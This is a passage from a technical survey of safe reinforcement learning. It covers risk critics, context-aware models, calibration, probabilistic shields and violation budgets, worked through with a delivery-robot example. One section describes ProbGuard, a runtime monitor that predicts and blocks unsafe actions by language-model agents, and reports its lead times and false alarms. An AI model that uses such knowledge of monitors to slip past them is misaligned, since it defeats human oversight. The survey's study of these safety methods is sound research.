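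*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses errors in the critic by training it to overestimate risk. The training objective raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. The two effects roughly cancel for actions common to both, so the estimates rise mainly for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none is below the threshold. In simulated tasks, the method led to up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods.

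Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. One term in the bound is √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)², where δ limits how much the policy may change and ε is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on the failure probability in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this term is 14. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here unless the critic's overestimate is large enough to offset the term.

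The extra caution applies to unfamiliar actions but not to unfamiliar contexts. If a robot has driven fast many times on dry floors, its risk estimate for driving fast on its first icy floor is no higher than on a dry one, unless its observations differ.

### Recent changes to the training signal

Bootstrapping can spread an error in one prediction to all the predictions that depend on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead trains mainly on outcomes. It labels each recorded state by whether a simulated four-legged robot stayed upright for the next H steps, and trains several networks to predict the label. The agent uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the predictions, which here is the average of the most pessimistic ones.

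The robot was trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground with random pushes and errors in its movements. It completed more episodes than a robot trained with PPO alone or one with a shield that looked only one step ahead. Predicting 25 steps, or half a second, ahead worked best. Predictions 50 steps ahead were harder to learn and often too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which could reduce the success rate.

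If an action is too risky, their filter changes it by:

shortfall · a/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

The shortfall is the amount by which the action misses the safety requirement, a is the direction in which changing the action most increases predicted safety, σ measures the disagreement between the networks, and λ is a fixed weight. Disagreement lowers the pessimistic safety estimate, so the filter intervenes sooner, but it also makes the correction smaller. If σ²/λ equals ‖a‖², the correction is half of what it would be if the networks agreed. In an unfamiliar context, the filter may therefore intervene early but correct the action too little.

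*Arrive and Survive* (2026) corrects a different error in critics that learn which goals an agent can reach. These critics learn from the places the agent later visited. If a fall ends the episode, the places it would have visited afterwards are missing from the data, and the critic overestimates the chance of reaching a goal. The correction multiplies the critic's estimate by the chance of survival, which the agent learns only from whether the episode ended in failure. In navigation and walking tasks, this improved both survival and success in reaching goals.

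### Learning the transition model instead

A critic's estimate applies to one policy, one definition of harm and one horizon. A learned transition model predicts the next state, so the agent can simulate any plan and count how often it ends in harm. If the operator declares a new area off limits, the critic needs retraining, while the agent can keep the same transition model and add a check on each simulated state. However, simulation takes time at every decision, and small errors build up from one simulated step to the next.

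In the block-lifting task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a recovery policy that planned with a learned transition model did much better than one that relied on the critic alone. They suggest that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

#### A latent variable for context

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, add context to the transition model. Their hidden context changes between episodes but stays fixed within each one. They predict the next state as a sum:

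s′ = f(s, a) + g(s, a, C)

The first part, f, is a prior model trained in a simulator without disturbances. The second part, g, corrects f using C, the transitions recorded so far in the episode. A neural network summarises C as a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that represents the context. Unlike the Bayesian belief over dry and icy floors, this method needs no list of possible contexts, but it needs training data from many of them.

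At each step, the agent plans as follows:

1. It generates many sequences of actions, each 20 steps long.
2. It simulates each sequence repeatedly, once with the full model and once with the prior model alone.
3. For each step at which the share of unsafe simulations exceeds a limit, it subtracts a penalty large enough to outweigh any possible reward.
4. It ranks the sequences by the CVaR of their scores, here the average over the worst simulations, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.
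5. It adds the result to C and plans again.

Simulating with the prior model protects the agent early on, when g is still inaccurate. In the experiments, this check significantly reduced violations with little loss of performance.

Chen and colleagues set the limit on unsafe simulations to zero, but a finite number of simulations can miss a danger. A plan that causes harm 5% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no harm in 20 simulations.

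Unsafe transitions are rare in the data, so a model can predict well overall but badly near a hazard. Chen and colleagues build each training batch by first putting all its unsafe transitions among the examples the model has to predict, then filling the batch with random safe ones. This reduced prediction error in unsafe regions without affecting it in safe ones.

The method was tested on a cart that swings up a pole and on a simulated robot arm that brings medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. The pole's length and mass, the cart's mass, and the patient's head movement varied between episodes. The method had fewer violations and higher rewards than a meta-learning method that retrained its network during each episode. A model-based method without context did better early in training but then stopped improving.

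Most of the remaining violations with the cart occurred when the lengths and masses were furthest from those in the simulator. With the robot arm, most occurred when the patient's head moved forward quickly. An average violation rate over all episodes would not show this pattern.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this approach by forecasting how the context will change and adjusting the safety constraints in advance.

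#### Planning for the worst plausible model

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use a learned model to stay safe during training. The model gives a prediction μ(s, a) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(s, a). They call it well calibrated if, with high probability, the true function f satisfies the following for every state and action at once:

|μ(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a)

Here β depends on the required confidence. The agent considers every transition function within these margins and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of them. It starts with policies already known to be safe. At first it chooses the accepted policies that lead to the most uncertain predictions, because reducing uncertainty allows it to accept more policies. Later it maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every episode's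 policy meets the budget with high probability.

In two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the cautious agent incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that planned with only the average prediction did incur costs. The agent's caution also lowered its final reward.

An approximate version was also tested on robots that navigate by camera. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. For the first 200,000 of its 5 million training steps (4%), the agent collected data without having to meet the budget. After that, it exceeded the budget far less than earlier methods did, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The proof doesn't cover this version, which uses several neural networks and adds λσ to the cost at each step, where the designer must tune the weight λ.

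In another test, As and colleagues trained the agent for 300,000 steps and then changed the motor strength and floor damping. Versions without the pessimistic cost, or without an optimiser designed to keep every update within the constraint, sometimes exceeded the budget after the change.

The guarantee assumes that one function f, plus random noise, describes the next state. A hidden floor condition violates this assumption because the same action in the same state has a different effect on ice. As the robot gathers data from both floors, its estimate settles on the average of their dynamics and σ shrinks, so the planner becomes less pessimistic even though the floor condition is still hidden.

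#### One context per simulation

Risk estimates also depend on how the planner samples contexts. The planners of Chen and colleagues and of As and colleagues sample from the model afresh at each simulated step, so a single simulation can mix several contexts. In the robot example, the planner would in effect draw a new floor at every step and so overestimate the overall chance of a fall, as the context-blind model does.

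Changing the floor at random during a simulation also hides the worst case, because no group of simulations then corresponds to an icy episode. When each simulation keeps its floor, the icy ones end in a fall 64.2% of the time and make up most of the worst tenth of outcomes.

### Right on average, wrong on every floor

A risk model is calibrated if harm occurs as often as it predicts. Among all cases where it predicts a probability of 0.01, for instance, harm should occur in 1%. Calibration within contexts is stricter:

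P(harm | prediction = p, context = c) = p for every p and c

Suppose a model predicts 0.0059 for every fast step. Over the first fast steps of 10,000 episodes, the expected numbers of falls are:

| Floor | Steps | Predicted falls | Actual falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 53.1 | 9 |
| Icy | 1,000 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Both | 10,000 | 59 | 59 |

The model predicts the total number of falls exactly, so it passes a test of overall calibration. But it predicts about six times too many falls on dry floors and less than an eighth of the falls on ice.

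Training on average error gives the model little reason to do better. If the outcome is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the mean squared errors on the first fast step are:

| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 on both floors | 0.00590 |
| 0.0059 on both floors | 0.00587 |
| 0.001 on dry floors, 0.05 on ice | 0.00565 |

Learning the difference between the floors reduces the error by less than 4%. A model that assigns zero probability to falling scores less than 1% worse than one that predicts the correct average risk. An engineer who compares models by this error could easily mistake an important improvement for noise.

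The most direct remedy is to include the context in the critic's input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a critic with a separate estimate for each combination of position, school time and option, where an option is a course of action that lasts several steps. A second version uses a neural network and raises its output to the second or fourth power, which helps it represent very small probabilities of staying safe. With the fourth power, an output of 0.1 represents a probability of 0.0001.

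Engineers can test calibration within contexts even if the robot has no ice sensor, because they know which test floors they have iced. But without a sensor, no model can pass this test on the first step, because it has to make the same prediction for floors with and without ice, and that prediction is wrong for at least one of them. Even after a slip, the updated belief gives a fall probability of 0.032, while the true value is either 0.001 or 0.05, depending on whether the floor is iced. When the context is hidden, an operator who wants every floor to be safe has to set the limit for the worst floor that is still plausible.

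### Rare failures and unfamiliar conditions

An estimate of a small probability depends on very few events. At the slow speed on a dry floor, the robot falls about once in 5,000 steps, so even a rough estimate takes tens of thousands of steps.

Many methods repeat recorded failures during training. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe records separately and draw a fixed share of each batch from both, so that as falls become rarer, the model doesn't forget how the robot used to fall. This helps the model recognise danger but distorts its probabilities. If falls make up half of the training examples when the true rate is 0.0059, they get about 168 times the weight they should, relative to safe steps. A model given the floor type would then learn a fall probability of 0.90 instead of 0.05 for a fast step on ice, and 0.14 instead of 0.001 on a dry floor.

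Giving failures extra weight in training raises a risk model's predicted probabilities but preserves their order, so a threshold chosen by experiment can still work. A limit stated as a probability works only if the designer first corrects the model's output. If failures are weighted w times as heavily as other outcomes and the model outputs q, the corrected probability is q/(q + w(1 − q)). If the model's inputs don't include the context, such as whether the floor is icy, the correction also assumes that each context is as common in use as in the training data.

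A network can also make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike any in its data. Training several networks from different starting points helps because their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. Ju and colleagues found that the predictions differed more under unfamiliar conditions and that the pessimistic estimate decreased before falls.

Disagreement among the networks can signal risk only if the situation looks unfamiliar to them. If they receive only position and speed, an icy corridor looks the same as a dry one. Networks trained on a large mix of both floors will all predict about the same average, so their agreement doesn't indicate whether the floor is icy. A model that also receives recent transitions, such as that of Chen and colleagues, can distinguish the floors once the wheels have slipped. Conformal prediction can add an error margin based on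 past mistakes, but a margin that holds on average across floors can still be too narrow on ice.

### ProbGuard: predicting harm by language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its actions, for example when operating a website or controlling a household robot. Many safety monitors for such agents check each action against fixed rules. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates whether the agent is heading for a violation. In one example, an agent turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action is unsafe in itself, but the risk of fire grows the longer the agent stays away.

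ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each combination of answers is one symbolic state. From recorded runs, it estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 to each count prevents a possible move from getting zero probability just because it is missing from the data. Suppose three states could follow a given state, one of them unsafe, and the agent left that state ten times without entering the unsafe one. The estimated probability of entering the unsafe state on the next move is then 1/13, or 7.7%.

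The result is a Markov chain, a transition model without separate actions, because its probabilities already reflect the agent's usual choices. While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard raises an alert.

#### Lead time and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested the alerts in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. The driver was Apollo, a system of neural networks and hand-written rules rather than a language model. Each chain came from 30 recorded runs. For these tests, the designers estimated probabilities from plain frequencies because adding 1 to each count made the theoretical data requirements impractical. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation, but it also raised false alarms in separate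 safe runs:

| Threshold θ | Shortest lead time | Median | Longest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At θ = 0.7, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its lead time of 38.66 seconds does not show that it can predict violations, because an alarm that is always on would also precede every violation. A threshold of 0.3 is more useful, but ProbGuard then alerts only once the estimated probability of a violation reaches 70%. In one scenario at this threshold, the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is less than the time a single check takes (about 0.1 seconds).

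The tests with a language model used GPT-4o-mini to control a simulated household robot. ProbGuard either stopped the agent when the predicted safety fell below the threshold or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue:

| Response to an alert | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
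| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent at θ = 0.9 was better on both measures than stopping it at θ = 0.5. The strictest setting prevented most harm, but mainly because it kept the agent from doing most of its work. However, a warning only helps if the language model acts on it, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

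#### What the symbols leave out

The symbolic states contain only what the designer chose to include. In the kitchen example, the chain doesn't distinguish boiling water from hot oil, or a user who asked the agent to hurry from one who didn't. If these differences affect what happens next, the chain averages over them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse description can violate the Markov assumption and bias the risk estimates, and that their statistical guarantees don't cover this error.

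If the delivery robot's chain had only the states "driving fast", "driving slowly" and "fallen", it would have the same problem as the context-blind model. Adding the statement "the wheels have slipped during this run" would separate some of the icy episodes from the dry ones. But each new statement can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state.

The 30 runs per scenario were too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. An error of 0.1 is ten times the robot's limit of 0.01 per step, and reducing the error to 0.01 would take roughly 100 times as many runs.

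The chain also depends on the agent that produced the data. ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during use, so its transition probabilities can become inaccurate when the language model or the kind of user request changes, even if the symbolic states stay the same.

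## Shields computed from known transition probabilities

A learned risk model can be wrong without anyone noticing. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the risk of each action exactly, and a shield can use the results to guarantee a limit on harm.

### Forbidding every possible failure

The original shield, by Alshiekh and colleagues, is computed from a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. The method treats the task as a game in which the environment may pick any of these outcomes. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in this region.

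One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and at most 1 litre per second flows out. After opening or closing, the valve must stay in that position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, however unlikely an overflow is, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

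The shield blocks an action only if the agent could no longer rule out harm after taking it, and inside the winning region at least one action is always allowed. But it treats a one-in-a-million risk like a certainty, so it would never let the delivery robot move. Shields of this kind can also be very restrictive in simulation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent trained purely for reward, although that agent's risk without a shield was just 12.5%.

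### Limiting the probability of harm

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the ban on any risk with a limit on its probability. As with the harm probability of a fixed policy, the calculation works backwards from the end, but it assumes that the agent takes the safest available action at every later step:

rₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · mₙ₋₁(s′)

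mₙ(s) = the smallest rₙ(s, a) over all actions a

Here rₙ(s, a) is the lowest probability of harm within n steps that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. The value of m is always 1 for an unsafe state, and m₀ is 0 for every other state. The computer calculates r₁ and m₁ for all states, then r₂ and m₂, and so on up to the chosen horizon. A simple shield allows an action if its r is at or below a fixed limit.

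For the robot with an ice sensor, the floor is part of the state and the horizon is 20 steps. Driving slowly is the safest later action on both floors, so the shield judges a fast step by the risk of driving fast once and then slowly 19 times:

| Model | Slow throughout | Fast once, then slow | Fast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Icy floor | 3.9% | 8.5% | 64.2% |
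| Context-blind | 0.8% | 1.3% | 11.2% |

With a limit of 5%, the shield blocks fast driving on ice and allows it on dry floors. A shield that uses the context-blind model calculates 1.3% and allows fast driving everywhere.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. A fast step is 1.2 times as risky as a slow one on a dry floor and 2.2 times as risky on ice, so the shield again blocks it only on ice. The safest action always passes this test. If the safest action carries no risk, however, the rule blocks every risky action, just as the original shield would.

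The shield was tested on Pac-Man, a video game in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. It used a lookahead of ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. Ten steps were too few to prevent several ghosts from surrounding the player. A longer lookahead would take more computation, and errors in the predicted behaviour of the ghosts would build up.

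### Small risks that add up

The shield calculates the risk of each action as if the agent would be careful afterwards. If the operator limits the risk of a fall to 10%, a fast step on ice passes because its calculated risk is 8.5%. The shield repeats this calculation at each step, so a robot that drives fast for all 20 steps passes every check, yet it falls in 64.2% of icy episodes.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to harm with high probability. They consider a stricter calculation that assumes the most dangerous later actions instead of the safest. On ice, a fast first step would then have a risk of 64% and a slow one 62%, so the shield would block both. Lowering the original limit to 5% keeps the robot safe, but it rules out a single fast step followed by slow driving, which the operator's 10% limit would allow.

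Heck and colleagues measured how badly a shield without memory can fail. In a simulated power-management task, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. The shield limited how much each action could add to the minimum risk, with limits of 1%, 5% and 20% in these tests. It allowed practically everything the reward-seeking agent did, and the probability of harm was 47.9%, the same as without a shield. In other tasks, the same shield was as restrictive as the original kind.

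### Violation budgets

To keep a limit over a whole run, the shield has to take into account the risk the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by adding a number q to the state. This is the violation budget, the harm probability that the shield still allows over the rest of the run. At the start, q equals the operator's limit p. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget q(s′) to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

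Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ m(s′)

The first condition stops the agent from increasing its average budget. The second uses m(s′), the lowest harm probability achievable from s′, so the agent can always keep within the budget it receives. An unsafe state has m = 1, so it uses a full unit of budget.

On ice with a limit of 10%, the robot starts with a risk budget of q = 0.10. A fast step causes a fall with probability 0.05, so if the robot stays upright, its remaining budget is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or 5.3%. Driving slowly for the remaining 19 steps carries a risk of 3.7%, so the shield allows the fast step. A second fast step would leave a budget of 0.3%, but the remaining 18 steps carry a risk of 3.5% even at slow speed, so the shield blocks it. The robot can also choose at random, and taking the second fast step with a probability of 33% uses the budget exactly. On a dry floor, it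 can drive fast throughout.

The proof that the limit holds is by induction on the number of steps, n. At n = 0, the chance of harm in every state is at most the state's budget, because only unsafe states have already led to harm and their budget is 1. Suppose the same is true within n steps. The chance of harm within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step chances from the next states, which is at most the average of their budgets. By the first condition, this average is at most the current budget. The bound therefore holds for every n, and the chance of ever causing harm is at most p. The argument applies to any policy that obeys the shield, including an untrained one, so the limit also holds during training.

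*RECREG* (2026) sets a separate risk budget for each step. If the budgets add up to no more than the overall limit, and a backup policy also meets that limit, the whole run meets it too. Fixing the budgets in advance can waste some of the allowed risk. For example, dividing a 10% limit equally among 20 steps gives 0.5% per step, which is too little for even one fast step on ice.

#### Why the agent has to plan the split

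Heck and colleagues prove that no shield based only on the agent's choices so far can both keep the probability of harm within a limit above zero and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50%. A safe policy can therefore take the harmful action in either state, but not in both.

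When the agent reaches the first state and picks the harmful action, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the second. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour there and allows the action. It does the same in the second state, so harm can become certain. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks the harmful action in both states, even if the agent would have taken it in only one.

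Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent assign its budgets before the next state is drawn at random. They prove that the best policy under their shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit, provided m is known exactly. In practice they use a slight overestimate of m, because an underestimate could give the agent a budget it can't keep to.

Heck and colleagues instead start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add permissions for choices that agents have made before. They keep each new permission only if the most dangerous behaviour that the shield would then allow is still within the limit. In the corridor with the pit, with a limit of 10%, this shield allowed about 20% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, compared with 2% for the original kind. The shield has to add permissions between episodes, because if it added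 them during an episode, it could allow the harmful action in whichever of the two states the agent reached.

#### Experiments with budgets

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield with PPO in six small simulated tasks, including crossing a bridge over lava and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The shielded agent stayed within the limits, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training and testing. In the bridge tasks and two others on a grid, it reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly on the bridge, where the direct route was too dangerous.

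Two standard algorithms for constrained MDPs, one of them Lagrangian, learned to stay within the limits but did not optimise the reward in any of the tasks. When the limit was loosened to 50%, one of the algorithms succeeded in the two tasks with reported results, but took much longer. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the transition probabilities relevant to safety, while the other algorithms had to learn about danger from experience.

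#### Budgets and rare contexts

The guarantee covers the whole run, so it can still average over contexts, as a budget on expected cost does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues represent a random starting situation as the first transition from a single start state. For the robot, this transition leads to a dry floor with probability 0.9 and to ice with probability 0.1. With a limit of 10%, the agent can assign budgets of 2% to the dry floor and 82% to ice, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. It can then earn the most reward by driving fast on both floors, although it falls in 64.2% of icy episodes.

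If the robot can see the floor, the designer can fix this simply by starting the shield after the floor is known and giving each floor a budget of 10%. The robot may then take one fast step on ice with certainty and a second with probability 33%.

### Nested constraints

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the budget method to rules that contain one probability inside another. The rules are in CPCTL, a formal language that *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) introduced along with a method for finding policies that satisfy such rules. *SC2* adds the aim of maximising reward.

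The rule in their experiments is:

P≥q ( always P≥0.6 ( never unsafe ) )

The inner part is true in a state if the agent has at least a 60% chance of avoiding harm forever from there. The whole rule requires that, with probability at least q, the agent visits only states where this is true. In the other states, an operator might want a human to take over. The state now includes a budget for each probability in the rule, expressed here as a chance of success, and a record of which parts of the rule must hold.

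Nested rules can also protect rare contexts. For the robot, a designer could require that, with probability 1, once chance has determined the floor, the probability of a later fall is at most 10%. CPCTL can express this rule. The rule excludes the split that allows an 82% probability of a fall on ice, because the 10% limit applies to each floor separately.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. An unsafe state can never satisfy the inner part of the rule, so the rule limits the total probability of harm, but only loosely, to 40% for q = 0.5 and 10% for q = 0.9. The paper reports the reward during training and relies on its proof to establish safety. When the neural network proposes an action that the rule forbids, the program mixes it with a permitted one until the result is allowed. A permitted action always exists, so the agent can't get stuck.

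### What the designer has to know

All these guarantees depend on a correct model. The original shield needs a list of possible outcomes, and its guarantee no longer applies if the water tank springs a leak that the list leaves out. A probabilistic shield also needs the probability of each outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* notes that long-term guarantees have traditionally required a complete model of the environment.

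The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, it can leave out the dots, which affect only the score. Jansen and colleagues reduced their model this way from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The model for a delivery robot's shield could leave out which parcel the robot is carrying if all parcels weigh the same, but it would have to include the floor.

A shield with memory can still be unsafe if its transition model ignores context. For example, a shield that calculates violation budgets from the context-blind fall probabilities, with a limit of 10%, allows 17 fast steps out of 20. The overall fall rate is 7.4%, within the limit, but on ice the robot falls in 58% of episodes.

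Some of the "known" probabilities in these papers are estimates. Jansen and colleagues counted how often the ghosts in small mazes moved in each direction, with separate counts for different positions of the player relative to the ghost. The resulting probabilities therefore depend partly on context, but the shield uses them as if they were exact. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call known safety dynamics a strong assumption and suggest that future work could learn cautious estimates instead. *ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model to attach risk budgets to states, but its conditions on the budgets hold only approximately.

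### When no action passes

A fixed limit can leave the agent without a permitted action. If the operator lowers the robot's limit to 1% per episode, even slow driving on ice is too risky at 3.9%, so the shield blocks every action there unless the robot can stand still.

Most shields then fall back on the safest action, which the relative limit of Jansen and colleagues always permits. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe shields for unknown probabilities that also allow actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one. This keeps the robot moving, but the 1% limit no longer holds. An operator who wants to rely on the limit has to know how often the shield uses the fallback and in which contexts.

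With violation budgets, this can't happen in the middle of a run, because every budget covers at least the lowest achievable risk. The limit may still be unachievable at the start, which the designer can check before training by comparing p with m for the starting state. The designer has to check each context separately, because the robot's lowest average risk of 0.75% would make a limit of 1% look achievable on ice too.

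### How the computation grows

If the agent can see the context and it stays fixed during an episode, the designer can compute one shield per context. Sixty contexts take 60 times as much computation as one, but the calculations can run in parallel. Each shield takes little computation for models of moderate size. Heck and colleagues calculated the minimum risks for up to 87,000 states in less than a second, and even their slowest shield then checked about 700 actions per second. Finding the transition probabilities for 60 contexts is likely to be much harder than computing the shields.

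If the context can change during an episode, the computer has to process all contexts together, and the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of contexts. Violation budgets add a number to every state and more choices to every action. These additions don't affect the calculation of minimum risks, but they can slow down learning.

Contexts that consist of several moving objects require the most computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects. In a maze with 60 positions, the player and four ghosts have 60⁵, or about 780 million, joint positions. Jansen and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the risk from each ghost separately, combining the results, and ignoring ghosts too far away to reach the player within ten steps. Their largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core. Calculating the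 risks separately can underestimate the danger, because the safest escape from one ghost may lead straight to another. It also doesn't help with contexts such as ice and a heavy load, which jointly affect the same fall probability.

Computing a shield is harder still when the context is hidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* points out that when the state is partly hidden, even finding policies that are certain to avoid harm is EXPTIME-complete, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Solvers often work well in practice, but they too need a model of every context that might apply.

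## Shields computed from estimated transition probabilities

A designer who does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them by counting. If the robot has fallen k times in N fast steps, the simplest estimate of its fall probability is k/N. This estimate can be badly wrong for rare events. A robot with a fall probability of 0.005 per step has a 37% chance of completing 200 steps without a fall. After such a run, a shield that relies on k/N would treat fast driving as free of risk. Several shields from 2026 therefore use a range of probabilities and assume the most dangerous values in it.

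### From counts to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for any frequency. After N independent tries, the true probability lies within this distance of the observed frequency, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) give the example of a die that never lands on a particular face in five throws. With δ = 0.1, the probability of that face could be anything from 0 to 0.55.

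Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the event is common or rare, which makes it wasteful for rare events such as falls. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of falls. Its upper end is the fall probability at which so few falls would occur with a chance of only δ/2. If the robot has not fallen at all in N tries, the upper end is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/N). With δ = 0.001, the two methods give:

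| Tries | Hoeffding margin | Clopper-Pearson upper end, no falls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.0038 |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.00038 |

Hoeffding's method requires more than 20,000 fast steps without a fall to show that the fall probability is below the operator's limit of 0.01, while the Clopper-Pearson interval requires 757. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that most earlier work on checking models from samples used Hoeffding's method. Better intervals and knowledge of the model's structure reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

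All the intervals in a model have to be correct at once, so designers usually divide the permitted error probability equally among the transitions. A confidence of 95% for a model with 50 uncertain transitions leaves δ = 0.001 for each, as in the table. With 5,000 transitions, δ drops to 0.00001, but Hoeffding's margin grows by only 27%. Dividing the data widens the margin much more. If 60 contexts share the same number of tries equally, the margin in each is almost eight times as wide.

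### The worst case within the intervals

An interval MDP gives a lower and upper probability for each transition. It is a kind of robust MDP, in which the true transition model may be any member of a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust MDP as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent called nature chooses the probabilities that are worst for the agent.

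A robust shield uses nature's worst choice to calculate risk. The calculation works backwards, as with known probabilities, but adds a maximum:

rₙ(s, a) = max Σ P(s′) · mₙ₋₁(s′)

mₙ(s) = the smallest rₙ(s, a) over all actions a

The maximum is taken over every set of probabilities P(s′) that fits the intervals for s and a and adds up to 1. To find it, the computer assigns each next state the lower bound of its interval, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state.

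For example, suppose a fast step can end in a fall (probability 0 to 0.04), a slip towards the stairs (0.01 to 0.10) or a normal position (0.85 to 0.99). The later risk is 1 after a fall, 0.1 after a slip and 0.01 from a normal position. The lower probabilities add up to 0.86. The worst case assigns the remaining 0.14 as follows: 0.04 to the fall, 0.09 to the slip and 0.01 to the normal position. The worst-case risk is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.86 × 0.01, or about 0.059.

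Intervals allow nature to choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This keeps the calculation fast but ignores that one context affects many transitions together. In the drone and mast example, a different side is fatal in each context, and the other is safe. An interval MDP only bounds the crash probability on each side between 0 and 1, so nature may make both sides fatal. The calculated risk of choosing a side by tossing a coin is then 100%, although the true risk is 50% in both contexts.

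### Why rare contexts look dangerous

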